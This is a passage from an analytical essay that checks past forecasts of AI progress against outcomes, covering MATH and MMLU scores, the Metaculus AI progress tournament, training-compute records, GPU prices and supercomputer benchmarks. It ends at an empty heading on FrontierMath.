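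Steinhardt also checked whether he had been right for the right reasons. He had expected MMLU scores to rise mainly because developers would build larger general-purpose models, and that is what happened. On MATH, he had named most of the sources of improvement but forgot that new models would also train on more general data. He also hadn't considered that a new record-holder might be worse than the old one in some respects. The 2023 record-holder had much less specialized mathematical training than Minerva.

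### Steinhardt's ranking of the forecasters

After the results came in, Steinhardt ranked Metaculus first, slightly ahead of himself. Next he placed the AI experts and then the superforecasters from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a separate forecasting contest. He ranked Hypermind last.

The ranking rests on two questions, one about MATH and one about MMLU. Steinhardt judged that Hypermind did better than Metaculus on MATH because its distribution was narrower and still contained the result. Hypermind came last because GPT-4's MMLU score was far outside its distribution, so its place depends on one model's result on one test. Hypermind's forecasters had less excuse than the others, since their contest stayed open until 14 August 2022, a month after Steinhardt published his reasoning. They had also missed badly on both tests the year before, which makes the low placing more believable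 than a single miss would.

The two middle places are less secure. The tournament had not asked about 2023, so Steinhardt judged its 2024 forecasts partly by comparing them with Metaculus' newer median for the same date. Judging forecasts against Metaculus makes it hard for anyone to beat Metaculus, so the comparison isn't independent evidence that Metaculus was more accurate. It was a reasonable stopgap in August 2023, when the 2024 results were still a year away.

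### The higher score that did not count

As the deadline approached, the median Metaculus forecast for MATH rose from 74% to 76.3%, further from the result of 69.6%. The result ended up just below the forecast's lower quartile. At face value, this suggests that forecasters expected too much progress.

But an AI system had scored 78.2% by then. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023), a model based on GPT-4 wrote many solutions to each problem. A second model, trained to judge whether each step was correct, estimated the probability that all of a solution's steps were right, and the system chose the solution with the highest probability. The official 69.6% came from the same OpenAI team's work, without the second model.

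Steinhardt, who had the final say in unclear cases, excluded the higher score because the second model had trained on problems from MATH's test set. The question allowed any training that did not use those problems. To teach the model, people had labelled about 800,000 steps in solutions to 12,000 problems, including 4,500 from the test set. Lightman and colleagues kept the other 500 test problems out of the training data and measured the score only on those, so the model had not seen the answers to the problems it was solving.

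If the 78.2% had counted, it would have been about 4 points above the July 2022 median and 2 points above the later one, so forecasters would have slightly underestimated the score instead of overestimating it. It would still have been below the upper quartile of both forecasts. A model that followed the rules would probably have scored between the two results, because the extra problems may explain part of the gain but are unlikely to explain all of it. On more than 200 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, released after the base model's training data had been collected, the same method scored 72.9%, against 61.3% for majority voting.

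The sample size makes the official miss look smaller still. With 500 problems, a score near 70% has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.696 \times 0.304}{500}} \approx 0.021,$$

or about 2 points. The gap between the result and the lower quartile is 1.1 points, which a different selection of 500 problems could easily have closed. The rule accounts for most or all of the apparent overestimate, and it would be a mistake to use this question as evidence that Metaculus users were too optimistic about AI.

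The reason the median rose is less clear. Lightman and colleagues published their work on 31 May 2023, a month before the deadline, and some forecasters may have seen the 78.2% score and assumed it would count. Others may have expected GPT-4 to do well.

### Calculators

In August 2023, a month and a half after the deadline, researchers reported 84.3% on MATH with a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. A reader mentioned this in a comment on Steinhardt's review of the forecasts, and one of the dataset's authors replied that such results shouldn't count. The competitions that supplied the problems forbid calculators, and the people whose scores served as a comparison worked without them. In one of these competitions, the AIME, a short program can try a thousand possible answers until one fits, so the test then measures whether a system can write a simple script.

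Other readers objected that the question's text contained no such rule. The restriction appeared in an early 2022 comment under an older Metaculus question about MATH, and forecasters on the new question might never have seen it. One of the objectors also argued that a model could in principle contain a calculator, since both run on the same kind of hardware. The dataset's author answered that exams that ban calculators don't ban mental arithmetic, and that he had no objection to calculators on MMLU because many of the exams behind it allow them.

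Using code makes MATH a worse test of reasoning, but a fair score for a forecast depends on the rule that forecasters could read. In July 2022, Steinhardt himself listed calculators among the likely sources of progress. He gave about a 50% chance that someone would try one if an industry laboratory published a paper focused on mathematics, so he evidently didn't think the rules excluded them.

The 84.3% score came too late to change the 2023 result, but the dispute over it does affect how accurate the longer forecasts look. In July 2022, the Metaculus median for June 2024 was 83%, and a system using code passed that score ten months early.

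### Question 8840, from 2021 to 2025

Barnett (2021) posted the older question, the one with the calculator comment, as number 8840, *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*. It opened on 13 December 2021, half a year before Minerva, and closed on 1 January 2025 after 76 people had forecast. The result was 94.8%. According to Metaculus, the median forecast at closing was 95.05%, with quartiles of 92.9% and 97.2%.

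This forecast was nearly exact, but that means little because OpenAI had published a score of 94.8% for its o1 model in September 2024, more than three months before the question closed. The forecast on 15 December 2021, the question's spot-scoring time, would be a much better test of foresight, but the medians from 2021 to 2023 are missing. The earliest available median is 94.2%, from when Metaculus counted 73 forecasters, nearly as many as at the end.

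Forecasts on the other MATH questions can roughly fill the gap. Hypermind and the newer Metaculus question both had medians for June 2024 and June 2025, and averaging each crowd's two medians approximates what it expected for the end of 2024.

| Forecast made | Crowd | Median for the end of 2024 | Error against 94.8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| August–September 2021 | Hypermind | about 41%* | 53 points too low |
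| July 2022 | Metaculus, newer question | about 86%* | 9 points too low |
| Date unknown, 73 forecasters | Metaculus, question 8840 | 94.2% | 0.6 points too low |
| At closing | Metaculus, question 8840 | 95.05% | 0.25 points too high |

*Midpoint of the medians for June 2024 and June 2025.

By August 2023, the median Metaculus forecast of the record score for June 2024 had risen from 83% to 88.9%. Since a record can't fall, a forecast for the end of 2024 consistent with that median would have been at most about 6 points too low.

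The error shrank unevenly as lead time fell. It dropped by 44 of the 53 points between autumn 2021 and July 2022, two and a half years before the end of 2024. Some of that drop may reflect the change of platform, because Hypermind's forecasters remained more cautious than Metaculus users even after Minerva, but most of it was probably due to Minerva. The crowd didn't anticipate Minerva's jump in scores, but they forecast later progress fairly well.

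Measuring errors in points also makes the later forecasts look better, because a score can't exceed 100%. A forecast of 86% could not have been more than 14 points too low. In July 2022 the Metaculus median implied that the best system at the end of 2024 would get about 14% of problems wrong, and it actually got 5% wrong. Forecasters therefore expected nearly three times as many mistakes as the best system made. Measured this way, they underestimated progress by much more than the 9-point error suggests, although by far less than Hypermind's forecasters did in 2021.

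Question 8840 has a community Baseline score of 55.3, but that average includes the final months, when the answer was almost certainly already public.

### Saturation

The best systems now score so close to the maximum on both tests that the scores hardly distinguish between them. By 2025 a model had scored 97.3% on the 500 MATH problems that Lightman and colleagues had set aside. The last recorded Metaculus forecast for the best MATH score in June 2025 had a median of 97.2%, with quartiles of 94.7% and 98.8%, and the site showed 94.6% for MMLU. Some of the remaining mistakes on tests like these may come from errors in the answer key.

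In July 2022, the median forecasts for June 2025 were 88% on MATH and 93% on MMLU. The MATH forecast was too low, since the record had passed 94% by the end of 2024. The MMLU forecast seems to have been close. Steinhardt had found it remarkable because it meant that a single model would match specialists across dozens of subjects. Metaculus closed the MATH question on 29 June 2025, after 60 people had forecast, and scheduled its resolution for 29 August.

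Epoch AI's *MATH Level 5* explains that the institute ran only the 1,324 hardest of MATH's 5,000 test problems because models had not yet mastered them. Forecasters have mostly moved on to harder benchmarks such as FrontierMath, where forecasts can still be far too high or far too low.

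## The AI progress tournament commissioned by Open Philanthropy

The MATH and MMLU questions cover only two tests, so a single result such as Minerva's can decide whether the forecasters look good or bad. In 2019, Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder now called Coefficient Giving, commissioned a tournament from Metaculus with many more questions. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, counted 111 questions, 69 of which had resolved unambiguously by June 2023. He used them to check whether forecasters tended to expect too little progress or too much.

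### Questions, rounds and prizes

Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Progress* opened in December 2020 with $50,000 in prizes, of which $43,500 was for forecasts and the rest for essays on the long-term future of AI. Its three rounds of about 30 questions began a month apart, and forecasters had roughly two months in each round to enter and update their forecasts. Most of the questions that have resolved concerned June 2021, January 2022 or February 2023, but lead times across the whole tournament ranged from six months to more than six years.

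The questions fell into four categories: record scores on benchmarks, computing power and its price, the number of new preprints (papers posted online before peer review) in various branches of AI, and economic indicators such as the share prices of technology companies. Metaculus lists 90 questions rather than 111, perhaps because some needed forecasts for several dates and Prieto counted each date separately.

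To qualify for a prize, people had to forecast every question in a round, including the longest-range ones. But Metaculus did not count those towards the ranking, because they would resolve after it paid the prizes. The prizes therefore rewarded accuracy only on the nearer dates. They also went only to the top five in each category, and a forecaster trying to place that high may do better with a bold, narrow forecast than with an honest one.

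The crowd was small. Metaculus's leaderboard for the last round lists 76 people, of whom 25 had forecast all 26 of the questions it counted and many of the others had forecast only one. The same few dozen people therefore made most of the forecasts, so a mistake they shared could affect many questions at once.

### How Prieto tested for bias

Prieto used the Metaculus prediction, the site's older aggregate, as it stood when each question closed. The questions closed between February and April 2021, mostly 4 to 22 months before the date they were about, so these forecasts are a better test of foresight than closing forecasts often are.

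He then calculated the outcome percentile for each question, and reversed it where a lower number meant faster progress, so that a high percentile always meant forecasters had underestimated progress. For example, lower is better for perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts a text. In a 2021 Metaculus question, forecasters predicted the best perplexity on WikiText-103, a language-modelling benchmark, by February 2023. The result was 14.8, and forecasters had given an 18% probability to a lower one, so the reversed percentile is 0.82.

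Prieto used a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare the 69 percentiles with the even spread expected from unbiased, well-calibrated forecasts. The test finds the largest gap between the two distributions and calculates how often chance alone would produce one at least that big. With all the questions pooled, the gap was too small to reject an even spread at the 5% level, and he found no evidence of bias.

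But opposite errors can cancel in a pooled test. Suppose a crowd forecasts five test scores and five paper counts, with these outcome percentiles:

| | | | | | | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test scores | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| Paper counts | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.25 |

The crowd underestimated every test score and overestimated every paper count. The pooled test doesn't detect these errors because the ten percentiles, taken together, are perfectly evenly spaced and average 0.5.

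### Results by category

The tournament's results look rather like that example. The averages below come from Prieto's percentiles for the individual questions.

| Category | Resolved questions | Faster progress than the median forecast | Average outcome percentile | Prieto's finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 32 | 20 | 0.63 | Underestimated |
| Compute | 10 | 2 | 0.24 | Overestimated |
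| Paper counts | 17 | 2 | 0.23 | Overestimated |
| Economic indicators | 10 | 3 | 0.37 | Slightly overestimated, not significant |

Prieto found a statistically significant difference between benchmarks and each of the other categories, except possibly economic indicators. He thought the results were consistent with AI improving surprisingly fast on well-defined tests while the attention it gets and its effects on the real world lag behind.

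These categories don't give that picture enough support, as he partly acknowledged. Several of the compute questions were about the TOP500, a list of the world's most powerful supercomputers. Those machines mostly run numerical simulations rather than AI, and some of the fastest have no graphics processors. Counts of preprints over six months may depend more on conference deadlines than on growth in the field. The economic misses also had causes outside AI. Forecasters expected Alphabet, Google's parent company, to be worth about $1.84 trillion in February 2023, but the question resolved at $1.05 trillion after the stock market slumped. The benchmark questions matter most for the AGI dates because they are the only ones that measure what AI systems can do.

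The 32 benchmark questions are weaker evidence than 32 independent questions would be, because they cover only 13 different measures, most of them on two or three dates. Treating the questions as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.52 to 0.74 for their average percentile, which only just excludes the 0.5 expected of an unbiased forecaster. If each measure counts once, the interval widens to about 0.45 to 0.78, so an unbiased crowd can't be ruled out.

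On the other hand, three questions pull the average down misleadingly. Two of them asked for the highest score on *Montezuma's Revenge*, the Atari game that is also part of the "weakly general AI" question. The record stayed at 43,791, the bottom of the range open to forecasters, so the outcome percentile was 0 however close they came. For January 2022 their median was 45,357, only 4% too high, and the forecast earned a log score of 6.82, the best of all 69. It still counts as the largest possible overestimate in the bias test. The forecast for February 2023 was much worse, with a median of about 1.5 million. Leaving out the three questions that resolved at the bottom of their range raises the benchmark average to 0.69, and the interval then excludes 0.5 even when each measure counts once. An underestimate is therefore more likely, but this conclusion depends on how one treats the *Montezuma's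 Revenge* questions.

The underestimates were also small. In all 20 cases where progress beat the median forecast, the median was within about 8% of the result. Hypermind's MATH forecast for 2022, made the same year, missed by far more. The tournament's forecasters often missed because their distributions were too narrow, so a result slightly above the median could fall in the top tenth of the forecast.

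### Object detection and reading comprehension

COCO is a set of photographs in which a system has to find objects and draw a box around each one. The score, called box average precision, runs from 0 to 100. Metaculus' 2020 question on COCO, which asked about June 2021, was the first of three tournament questions about the record:

| Date forecast | Closed | Community median | Metaculus prediction, median | Result | Outcome percentile |
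|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | February 2021 | 57.5 | 57.4 | 58.7 | 0.97 |
| January 2022 | March 2021 | 59.3 | 58.9 | 63.3 | 0.93 |
| February 2023 | April 2021 | 62.8 | 63.5 | 65.4 | 0.78 |

The percentiles are for the Metaculus prediction. For June 2021 it was almost the same as the record at the time, with half of its probability within a range of 0.3 points. About a month after the question closed, a new paper raised the record. Prieto did not think the rise was large compared with those of earlier years, and he couldn't tell why forecasters had been so sure that nothing would change. The miss for January 2022 was larger, at about four points, and Metaculus gives the community a Baseline score of −49.9, where an even spread of probability would score 0. By February 2023 the forecast was higher and wider, and the result was less surprising.

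On several other image benchmarks, forecasters seem to have lowered their expectations as weeks passed without a new record. In the first round, their early forecast for an index of image-classification scores was close to the eventual result, but it fell while the question was open, and the result was at the 96th percentile of their forecast. A few weeks without news are weak evidence that progress has stopped, particularly when researchers publish in bursts around conferences.

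By contrast, the record on SQuAD2.0, a test of reading comprehension, stopped rising. Systems answer questions about short passages, and the exact-match rate is the share of answers that match a reference answer word for word. The record was 90.9% on all three forecast dates. On Metaculus, the community median was 90.8% for June 2021, slightly too low, and 91.1% for January 2022, slightly too high. For February 2023, the median in Metaculus' *What will the highest Exact Match rate of the best-performing model* (2021) was 92%, and the result was below even the lower quartile of 91.4%. The forecasters had expected the score to keep creeping up. A record can stand still because the remaining problems are hard or because researchers have lost interest in the test, and these questions don't show which happened here.

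### Lead time and the direction of the error

For both COCO and SQuAD2.0, the outcome percentile was lower for forecasts made further ahead. The same is true of the benchmark questions as a whole and of the paper counts.

| Date forecast | Time from closing | Average percentile, benchmarks | Average percentile, paper counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | about 4 months | 0.77 | 0.34 |
| January 2022 | about 10 months | 0.65 | 0.20 |
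| February 2023 | about 22 months | 0.47 | 0.13 |

Forecasters tended strongly to underestimate benchmark progress at four months, but this tendency had disappeared at 22. This is probably partly because many of them set their four-month medians at or near the current record. A record can only improve, so any new record meant they had underestimated progress. Over two years they allowed for steady progress, and on some tests for too much. The numbers are rough because each cell has 11 or fewer questions. Without the three questions that resolved at the bottom of their range, the last two benchmark averages would be 0.73 and 0.58, a gentler decline.

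This weakens any argument from the tournament that the AGI dates are too late, because AGI forecasts look years ahead and the tournament's longest-range resolved benchmark questions show little bias. The 42 questions outside Prieto's sample include those with the longest lead times, which would be even more relevant. His sample also ends early. Most of the forecasts came due before or very soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and he wrote that the period had felt qualitatively different from the middle of 2023.

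### Accuracy

The tournament forecasts had an average log score of 0.701 at closing, compared with 2.17 for all resolved numeric and date questions on Metaculus. A forecast that spreads its probability evenly over the question's range scores 0, and each extra point doubles the probability density at the true value. A score of 0.701 means a density about 1.6 times that of the even spread, and 2.17 means about 4.5 times. About 70% of the tournament forecasts did better than an even spread, and about 30% did worse. Prieto concluded that Metaculus had narrowly beaten chance despite the prize money, and suggested that the questions may have been harder than usual or have attracted less effort.

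A few questions strongly affect the average. Two questions about the price of graphics cards, which rose sharply after the pandemic, account for the drop from 0.93 to 0.70. On benchmarks, all of the gain over chance came from five questions whose answers were at or very near the existing record. The average score on the other 27 was slightly below 0.

Mühlbacher, who co-wrote Metaculus' own study of its AI questions, objected to "narrowly" in a comment under Prieto's post in August 2023. He gave the example of forecasting the total of two dice. A perfect forecast gives each total its true probability, from 1 in 36 for a 2 to 6 in 36 for a 7, while an even spread gives each of the 11 possible totals 1 in 11. The perfect forecast gives a higher probability than the even spread only to totals from 5 to 9, which come up in 24 of 36 cases. So even a perfect forecaster beats the even spread only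 two-thirds of the time, less often than the tournament's crowd, which did so 70% of the time. Prieto liked the example but replied that an even spread had seemed the best available baseline for these questions. The example shows that the crowd's 70% isn't a sign of failure, but it doesn't explain the low average score, which takes into account how much better or worse each forecast was than the even spread.

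Mühlbacher's other objection does affect the average. Many tournament questions closed more than a year before they resolved, which is unusual on Metaculus, so comparing scores at closing puts the tournament at a disadvantage. He thought averaging scores over the time each question was open would be fairer, and would probably change the size of the gap without reversing it. Prieto agreed that this was an important caveat.

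Within the tournament, Prieto found no relation between a question's log score and the time from closing to resolution, but the data are too noisy to show whether accuracy fell with lead time. His 95% interval for the effect runs from −0.002 to 0.002 points per day. The longest forecasts ran 18 months longer than the shortest, and over that period a change of about 1.1 points in either direction would fit within the interval. That is more than the average score. The log score also doesn't distinguish underestimates from overestimates, so the shift from one to the other would not necessarily show up in it.

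Questions with more forecasters or more forecasts did not score better. All the questions had between 25 and 100 forecasters, and Prieto suspected that adding people makes little difference beyond the first 25 or so.

### Would the bias last?

Mühlbacher also asked whether the benchmark result was a statistical accident or a bias that would persist. Prieto was about 80% confident that Metaculus forecasters had underestimated benchmark progress so far. He did not assume they would continue to, because they might have learned to expect more, as he had, and because AI progress might slow down, though he wouldn't bet on it. A week later Mühlbacher announced a Metaculus question on the average outcome percentile of future benchmark questions, where a value above 0.5 would mean that the community prediction was still too low. He warned forecasters that they might overreact to Prieto's post by expecting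 too much.

The July 2022 forecasts for MATH and MMLU showed no clear tendency to overestimate or underestimate progress, which gives some support to the idea that forecasters were learning. But they cover only two questions, and Prieto had warned that nobody had thoroughly checked his results.

### The earlier round of 2019 and 2020

In late 2019 and early 2020, before the tournament, Metaculus put a series of AI questions to a mix of its top users and AI safety experts on a separate part of its site. Prieto analysed the 34 questions that had resolved, 23 binary and 11 numeric or date, and found no evidence of bias in either type. The average log score on the numeric and date questions was 1.766, far above the tournament's 0.701. Selecting the forecasters may have raised the score, but the questions were different, so we can't conclude from the scores that these forecasters were better.

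On the binary questions, he found very weak evidence that the forecasts were underconfident, meaning too close to 50%. His estimate implies that events given a 70% chance happened about 85% of the time, but it is uncertain enough that the forecasts could have been well calibrated.

The lack of bias in this round is consistent with the later benchmark result. With 11 questions, an unbiased forecaster's average percentile would vary by about 0.17 on either side of 0.5. The tournament's average of 0.63 on benchmark questions falls within that range, and Prieto had too few questions to analyze benchmarks separately.

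## Records in computing power

In the tournament, forecasters expected too little progress on benchmarks and too much in computing power. But only two of the ten resolved compute questions were about training AI. Six were about the TOP500 supercomputers and two were about the price of graphics cards, so there is far less evidence on whether forecasters overestimated the computing power that goes into AI models.

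### Estimating training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that a developer uses to train a model. For most language models a good approximation is

$$C \approx 6ND,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and $D$ is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) it trains on. Each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition when the model processes a token, and working out how to adjust that parameter takes about four more operations. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so its training took about $3.6 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP.

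Another way to estimate training compute is to multiply the number of chips by their peak speed, the share of that speed they reach in practice, and the training time. Epoch AI lists 16,384 H100 chips for Llama 3.1 405B. Each has a peak speed of about $10^{15}$ FLOP per second. Assuming they reach 40% of that speed, they would need about 64 days to reach the same total. Assuming 30% or 50% instead would change the compute estimate by a quarter.

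If a developer publishes too little for either method, Epoch sometimes estimates the compute from the training cost or the model's benchmark scores, according to Our World in Data, which republishes Epoch's figures.

Forecasters care about training compute because, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, more compute, power and data have consistently led to better performance. Training compute also depends on budgets and chip supply, which are easier to extrapolate than a system's abilities. Governments have used it to decide which models to regulate, with thresholds of $10^{25}$ FLOP in the EU's AI Act and $10^{26}$ in the US AI Diffusion Framework (Kumar and Manning, 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*).

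### The largest training runs

Both of the tournament's questions about AI training come from Metaculus' *What will be the maximum compute (in petaFLOPS-days) ever used in training* (2021). A petaFLOPS-day is $8.64 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP. The table converts the forecasts for those questions to FLOP and adds three later Metaculus questions.

| Question | Opened | Median | Time of forecast | Result | Error |
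|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest run by 14 January 2022 | January 2021 | 1.4×10²⁴ FLOP | about 10 months ahead | 1.2×10²⁴ | 1.2 times too high |
| Largest run by 14 February 2023 | January 2021 | 4.9×10²⁴ FLOP | about 22 months ahead | 2.7×10²⁴ | 1.8 times too high |
| GPT-4's training compute | January 2022 | 1.3×10²⁵ FLOP | last before resolution | 2.1×10²⁵ | 1.6 times too low |
| Most expensive run, probably for 2023 | June 2023 | $128 million | at most 6 months ahead | $178 million | 1.4 times too low |
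| Largest training cluster by the end of 2023 | August 2023 | 27,900 chips | at most 5 months ahead | 50,900 | 1.8 times too low |

The medians for the largest run are Metaculus predictions, and the others are community predictions.

The overestimates from 2021 are smaller than they look. Prieto's data give the January 2022 result an outcome percentile of 0.12, but the result lies between the lower quartile and the median in the same data. If those quartiles are right, the percentile should be about 0.4.

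The February 2023 result depended heavily on when the deadline fell, as the MATH result did with Minerva. OpenAI had almost certainly finished training GPT-4 before the deadline but released it one month after. If the deadline had been a month later, the result would have been about $2.1 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, four times the median forecast and twice the upper quartile. The tournament's longest-range forecast of AI training compute would then have been a large underestimate.

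Metaculus opened the GPT-4 question on 19 January 2022 and resolved it on 23 October 2023. The last median forecast may therefore date from after GPT-4's release, when forecasters could already read outside estimates, so it is a poor test of foresight.

The other two questions had few forecasters. Metaculus' *What will the most expensive AI training run be* (2023) had 17, and the result was well within their quartiles of $60 million and $214 million. Metaculus' *How large will the largest cluster used to train an AI model* (2023) had seven, and the result was far above their upper quartile of 33,550 chips. By autumn 2025 the cluster question had 42 forecasters, and the site showed 200,000 chips for 2024 and more than 300,000, the top of the question's range, for 2025. The cost and cluster results may also describe the same training run, which would make them closer to one piece of evidence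 than two.

Metaculus' *AI Training and Compute* collects only 23 questions, and many of the relevant ones will take years to settle. The question about the largest run closed in March 2025, but its final resolution is scheduled for the end of 2030. Metaculus' *What will be the highest estimated computation (in FLOP) used* (2022) is scheduled to finish in April 2124. The few results so far don't establish a bias in either direction.

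### Secrecy and model size

OpenAI has never said how much compute it used for GPT-4. The Metaculus result agrees with outside estimates, such as the one in Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, about $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. Such estimates can easily be as far off as the forecasts they are used to judge, so when a forecast appears to be off by a factor of 1.6, part of that gap may come from error in the estimate.

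*If GPT-4 is announced before 2025, how many parameters will it have* (RyanBeck, 2022) drew 70 forecasters, whose final median was 1,765 billion parameters. The question resolved as ambiguous in January 2025. Metaculus doesn't score ambiguous questions, so secrecy about model details leaves some of the most important models out of its track record.

Questions about government thresholds can also fail for political reasons. Metaculus' *Will the US government deem that an AI model has been trained* (2024) asked whether the government would find, before 2026, that a model had been trained with more than $10^{26}$ FLOP. The question opened on 15 February 2024, and the community prediction was 90% when Metaculus annulled the question on 20 January 2025. Metaculus gives no reason, but on the same day President Trump revoked the executive order that had required developers to report training runs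 of that size.

A developer can greatly increase a model's parameter count without a matching increase in compute by making the model sparse, so that it uses only some of its parameters for each input. *Will a 100 trillion parameter deep learning model be trained before 2026?* (Barnett, 2020) opened in February 2020 and resolved yes in March 2022, almost four years before its deadline. The last community prediction was 90%, but it may have followed the news.

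The follow-up, Metaculus' *Will a dense machine learning model with at least 100 trillion parameters* (2023), counts only models that use all their parameters for every input. Its community prediction fell from 28% with 35 forecasters to 15% with 70 by autumn 2025. The low odds make sense because training such a model at about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio DeepMind used for Chinchilla, would take $1.2 \times 10^{30}$ FLOP, more than 50,000 times as much as GPT-4. Treating the two questions as equivalent measures of scale would lead to opposite conclusions.

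### Graphics-card prices

In *What will be the average top price performance*, Metaculus users forecast how much graphics speed a dollar would buy, measured in points on the G3D Mark test. In early 2021, the median Metaculus prediction for June was 62.9 points per dollar, and the result was 40.8. For January 2022, the community median was 68.1, and the result was below 40, the bottom of the question's range. Prieto used a value of 23.2, about a third of the median.

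He attributed the miss to supply disruptions after the pandemic and to cryptocurrency miners, who were buying the same cards. Each dollar bought less speed because the cards' prices had risen so much. Forecasters had extrapolated improvements in the technology and left almost no room for a shortage. The figure later recovered to 80.1.

Once the shortage was under way, another small group made the opposite mistake and expected high prices to last too long. *When will used/pre-owned RTX30 series Nvidia GPUs suitable for deep learning sell* (NavinF, 2022), which opened on 11 February 2022, asked when second-hand cards would cost less than their retail price. Its 15 forecasters gave a median date of August 2023, but prices fell below retail by 31 May 2022.

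Neither question is a good guide to the largest AI models. G3D Mark measures how fast a card draws 3D graphics, and leading laboratories mostly train on data-centre chips. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU Price-Performance* uses a more relevant measure, FLOP per second per dollar, for 470 graphics processors released between 2006 and 2021. Even that measure can fall during a shortage if it is calculated from street prices.

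### Supercomputers

The clearest long-range overestimate of progress concerns the first supercomputer to reach an exaFLOPS, or $10^{18}$ operations per second. Greg (2017) opened *When will the first exaflop performer appear?* in January 2017, and 81 people made forecasts before it closed at the end of 2018. Their median was 19 August 2020, about 20 months after closing. The answer was 30 May 2022, so the wait was twice as long as they expected. Because forecasting had stopped more than three years before the result, forecasters could not use later news to improve the median.

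Forecasts of the combined speed of the TOP500 were also too high on every date that has resolved:

| List | Time from closing | Metaculus prediction, exaFLOPS | Result, exaFLOPS | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | about 4 months | 3.17 | 2.80 | 13% too high |
| November 2021 | about 8 months | 3.95 | 3.04 | 30% too high |
| November 2022 | about 19 months | 5.42 | 4.86 | 11% too high |

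In Metaculus' *What will be the sum of the performance (in exaFLOPS)*, the community median for November 2021 was slightly worse, at 4.07 exaFLOPS. These results overlap heavily, since a machine missing from one list is often missing from the next. *What will the mean of the year-over-year growth rate of the sum* covered the three years to November 2023. The median forecast was 51% a year, and the result was 38%.

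The TOP500 includes only machines whose operators submit results, and Prieto recalled that China had under-reported its supercomputers. Under-reporting would lower the listed total and raise the US share. In November 2022, the total was lower than forecast, and the United States had 43.7% of the listed performance, compared with a median forecast of 38.6%. Some of the apparent shortfall may therefore be due to missing entries rather than slower construction.

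Participation matters even more for Graph500, which ranks machines by how quickly they search large networks of linked data, measured in GTEPS, or billions of links followed per second. For one Metaculus question, forecasters predicted how many machines would reach 900 GTEPS, far below the 204,068 that the supercomputer Fugaku has reached. They had to estimate how many capable machines would exist and how many of their operators would run the test. A low count could mean that operators had lost interest in the ranking, which would not be evidence about AI.

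### The record since GPT-4

By the time RAND, a US research organization, posted a question about a training run of $10^{27}$ FLOP, Epoch's highest estimate was $5 \times 10^{26}$ for xAI's Grok 4. That is about 24 times GPT-4's total. Grok 4 came out 28 months after GPT-4, so the largest estimated run doubled about every six months. Grok 4 also passed the $10^{26}$ threshold before 2026, so forecasters who gave the annulled question a 90% probability were probably right about the technology, although the government never settled the matter.

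Grok 4 may no longer be the largest model by training compute, and may not have been the largest even in its time. Epoch AI's database covers more than 3,700 models, but Epoch can estimate training compute for only some of them. Google, for example, didn't report precisely how many chips it used for Gemini Ultra. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's question *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model*, which asks about the period before June 2027, gives a developer's statement priority over Epoch's estimate. If neither exists, the organizers will consult experts or other research groups. A developer that doesn't disclose its training compute can therefore delay or even prevent recognition of a record.

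According to Epoch's report on scaling to 2030, electricity is unlikely to stop growth in training compute soon. Companies were already discussing data-centre campuses of 1 to 5 gigawatts, which could support training runs of $10^{28}$ to $3 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP, or 20 to 600 times the estimate for Grok 4.

### Better scores with less compute

Benchmark scores could beat forecasts while compute fell short partly because most of the compute questions weren't about AI training. But there is also a real gap between compute and performance. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that new training techniques and better data make comparable models about three times cheaper to develop each year. At that rate, efficiency improves over 22 months by a factor of

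$$3^{22/12} \approx 7.5.$$

The $2.7 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP run that settled the February 2023 question would then be equivalent to about $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP at the efficiency of April 2021, when the forecast closed. A forecaster who correctly predicted the size of the largest run but expected no gain in efficiency would have badly underestimated what the resulting model could do. Only about six months of efficiency gains would make up for a shortfall by a factor of 1.8.

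Most of Minerva's gain on MATH came from technical training text and majority voting rather than from a larger model. The voting used extra compute after training, which training compute totals leave out. More developers were also working at a large scale. Epoch AI's *Tracking Large-Scale AI Models* counts 11 models above $10^{23}$ FLOP in 2020 and 81 by 2024. This gave more chances for someone to find a better method, even if the largest training run grew slowly.

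The tournament results can't show whether forecasters underestimated efficiency, because none of the resolved questions was directly about efficiency, and forecasters may have predicted benchmark scores and compute without reconciling the two. At 22 months, the benchmark forecasts also showed little bias in either direction, so there was little gap for efficiency to explain. Epoch's compute figures can't always test the idea either. Where Epoch has inferred a model's compute from its benchmark scores, using the estimate to measure efficiency would be circular, because the estimate already depends on an assumed relation between compute and scores.

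## The hard benchmarks of 2025 and 2026

By the end of 2024 the best AI systems had nearly mastered MATH and MMLU, and researchers were writing tests meant to stay hard for years. Metaculus users forecast scores on several of these tests for the end of 2025. Many of those forecasts date from the months around 20 December 2024, when OpenAI announced o3, a model that it later reported had reached gold level in programming. The announcement surprised forecasters on some tests and led some of them to forecast scores that were too high on others.

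### ARC before o3

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is a collection of visual puzzles by the AI researcher François Chollet. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of a pair into the second. Metaculus' *By what year will an AI achieve at least 85%* (2024) opened in July 2024. Its median forecast was 8 July 2026, with quartiles of June 2025 and March 2028. The question resolved as 20 December 2024, a year and a half before the median and six months before the lower quartile.

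Only four people had forecast, too few to call a crowd. A similar Metaculus question, *When will an AI system achieve a score of at least 85%*, had a median of February 2026 with six forecasters and July 2025 with eleven. If o3's score counted there too, the July 2025 median was about seven months late. Either way, both misses come from the same announcement.

### FrontierMath after o3

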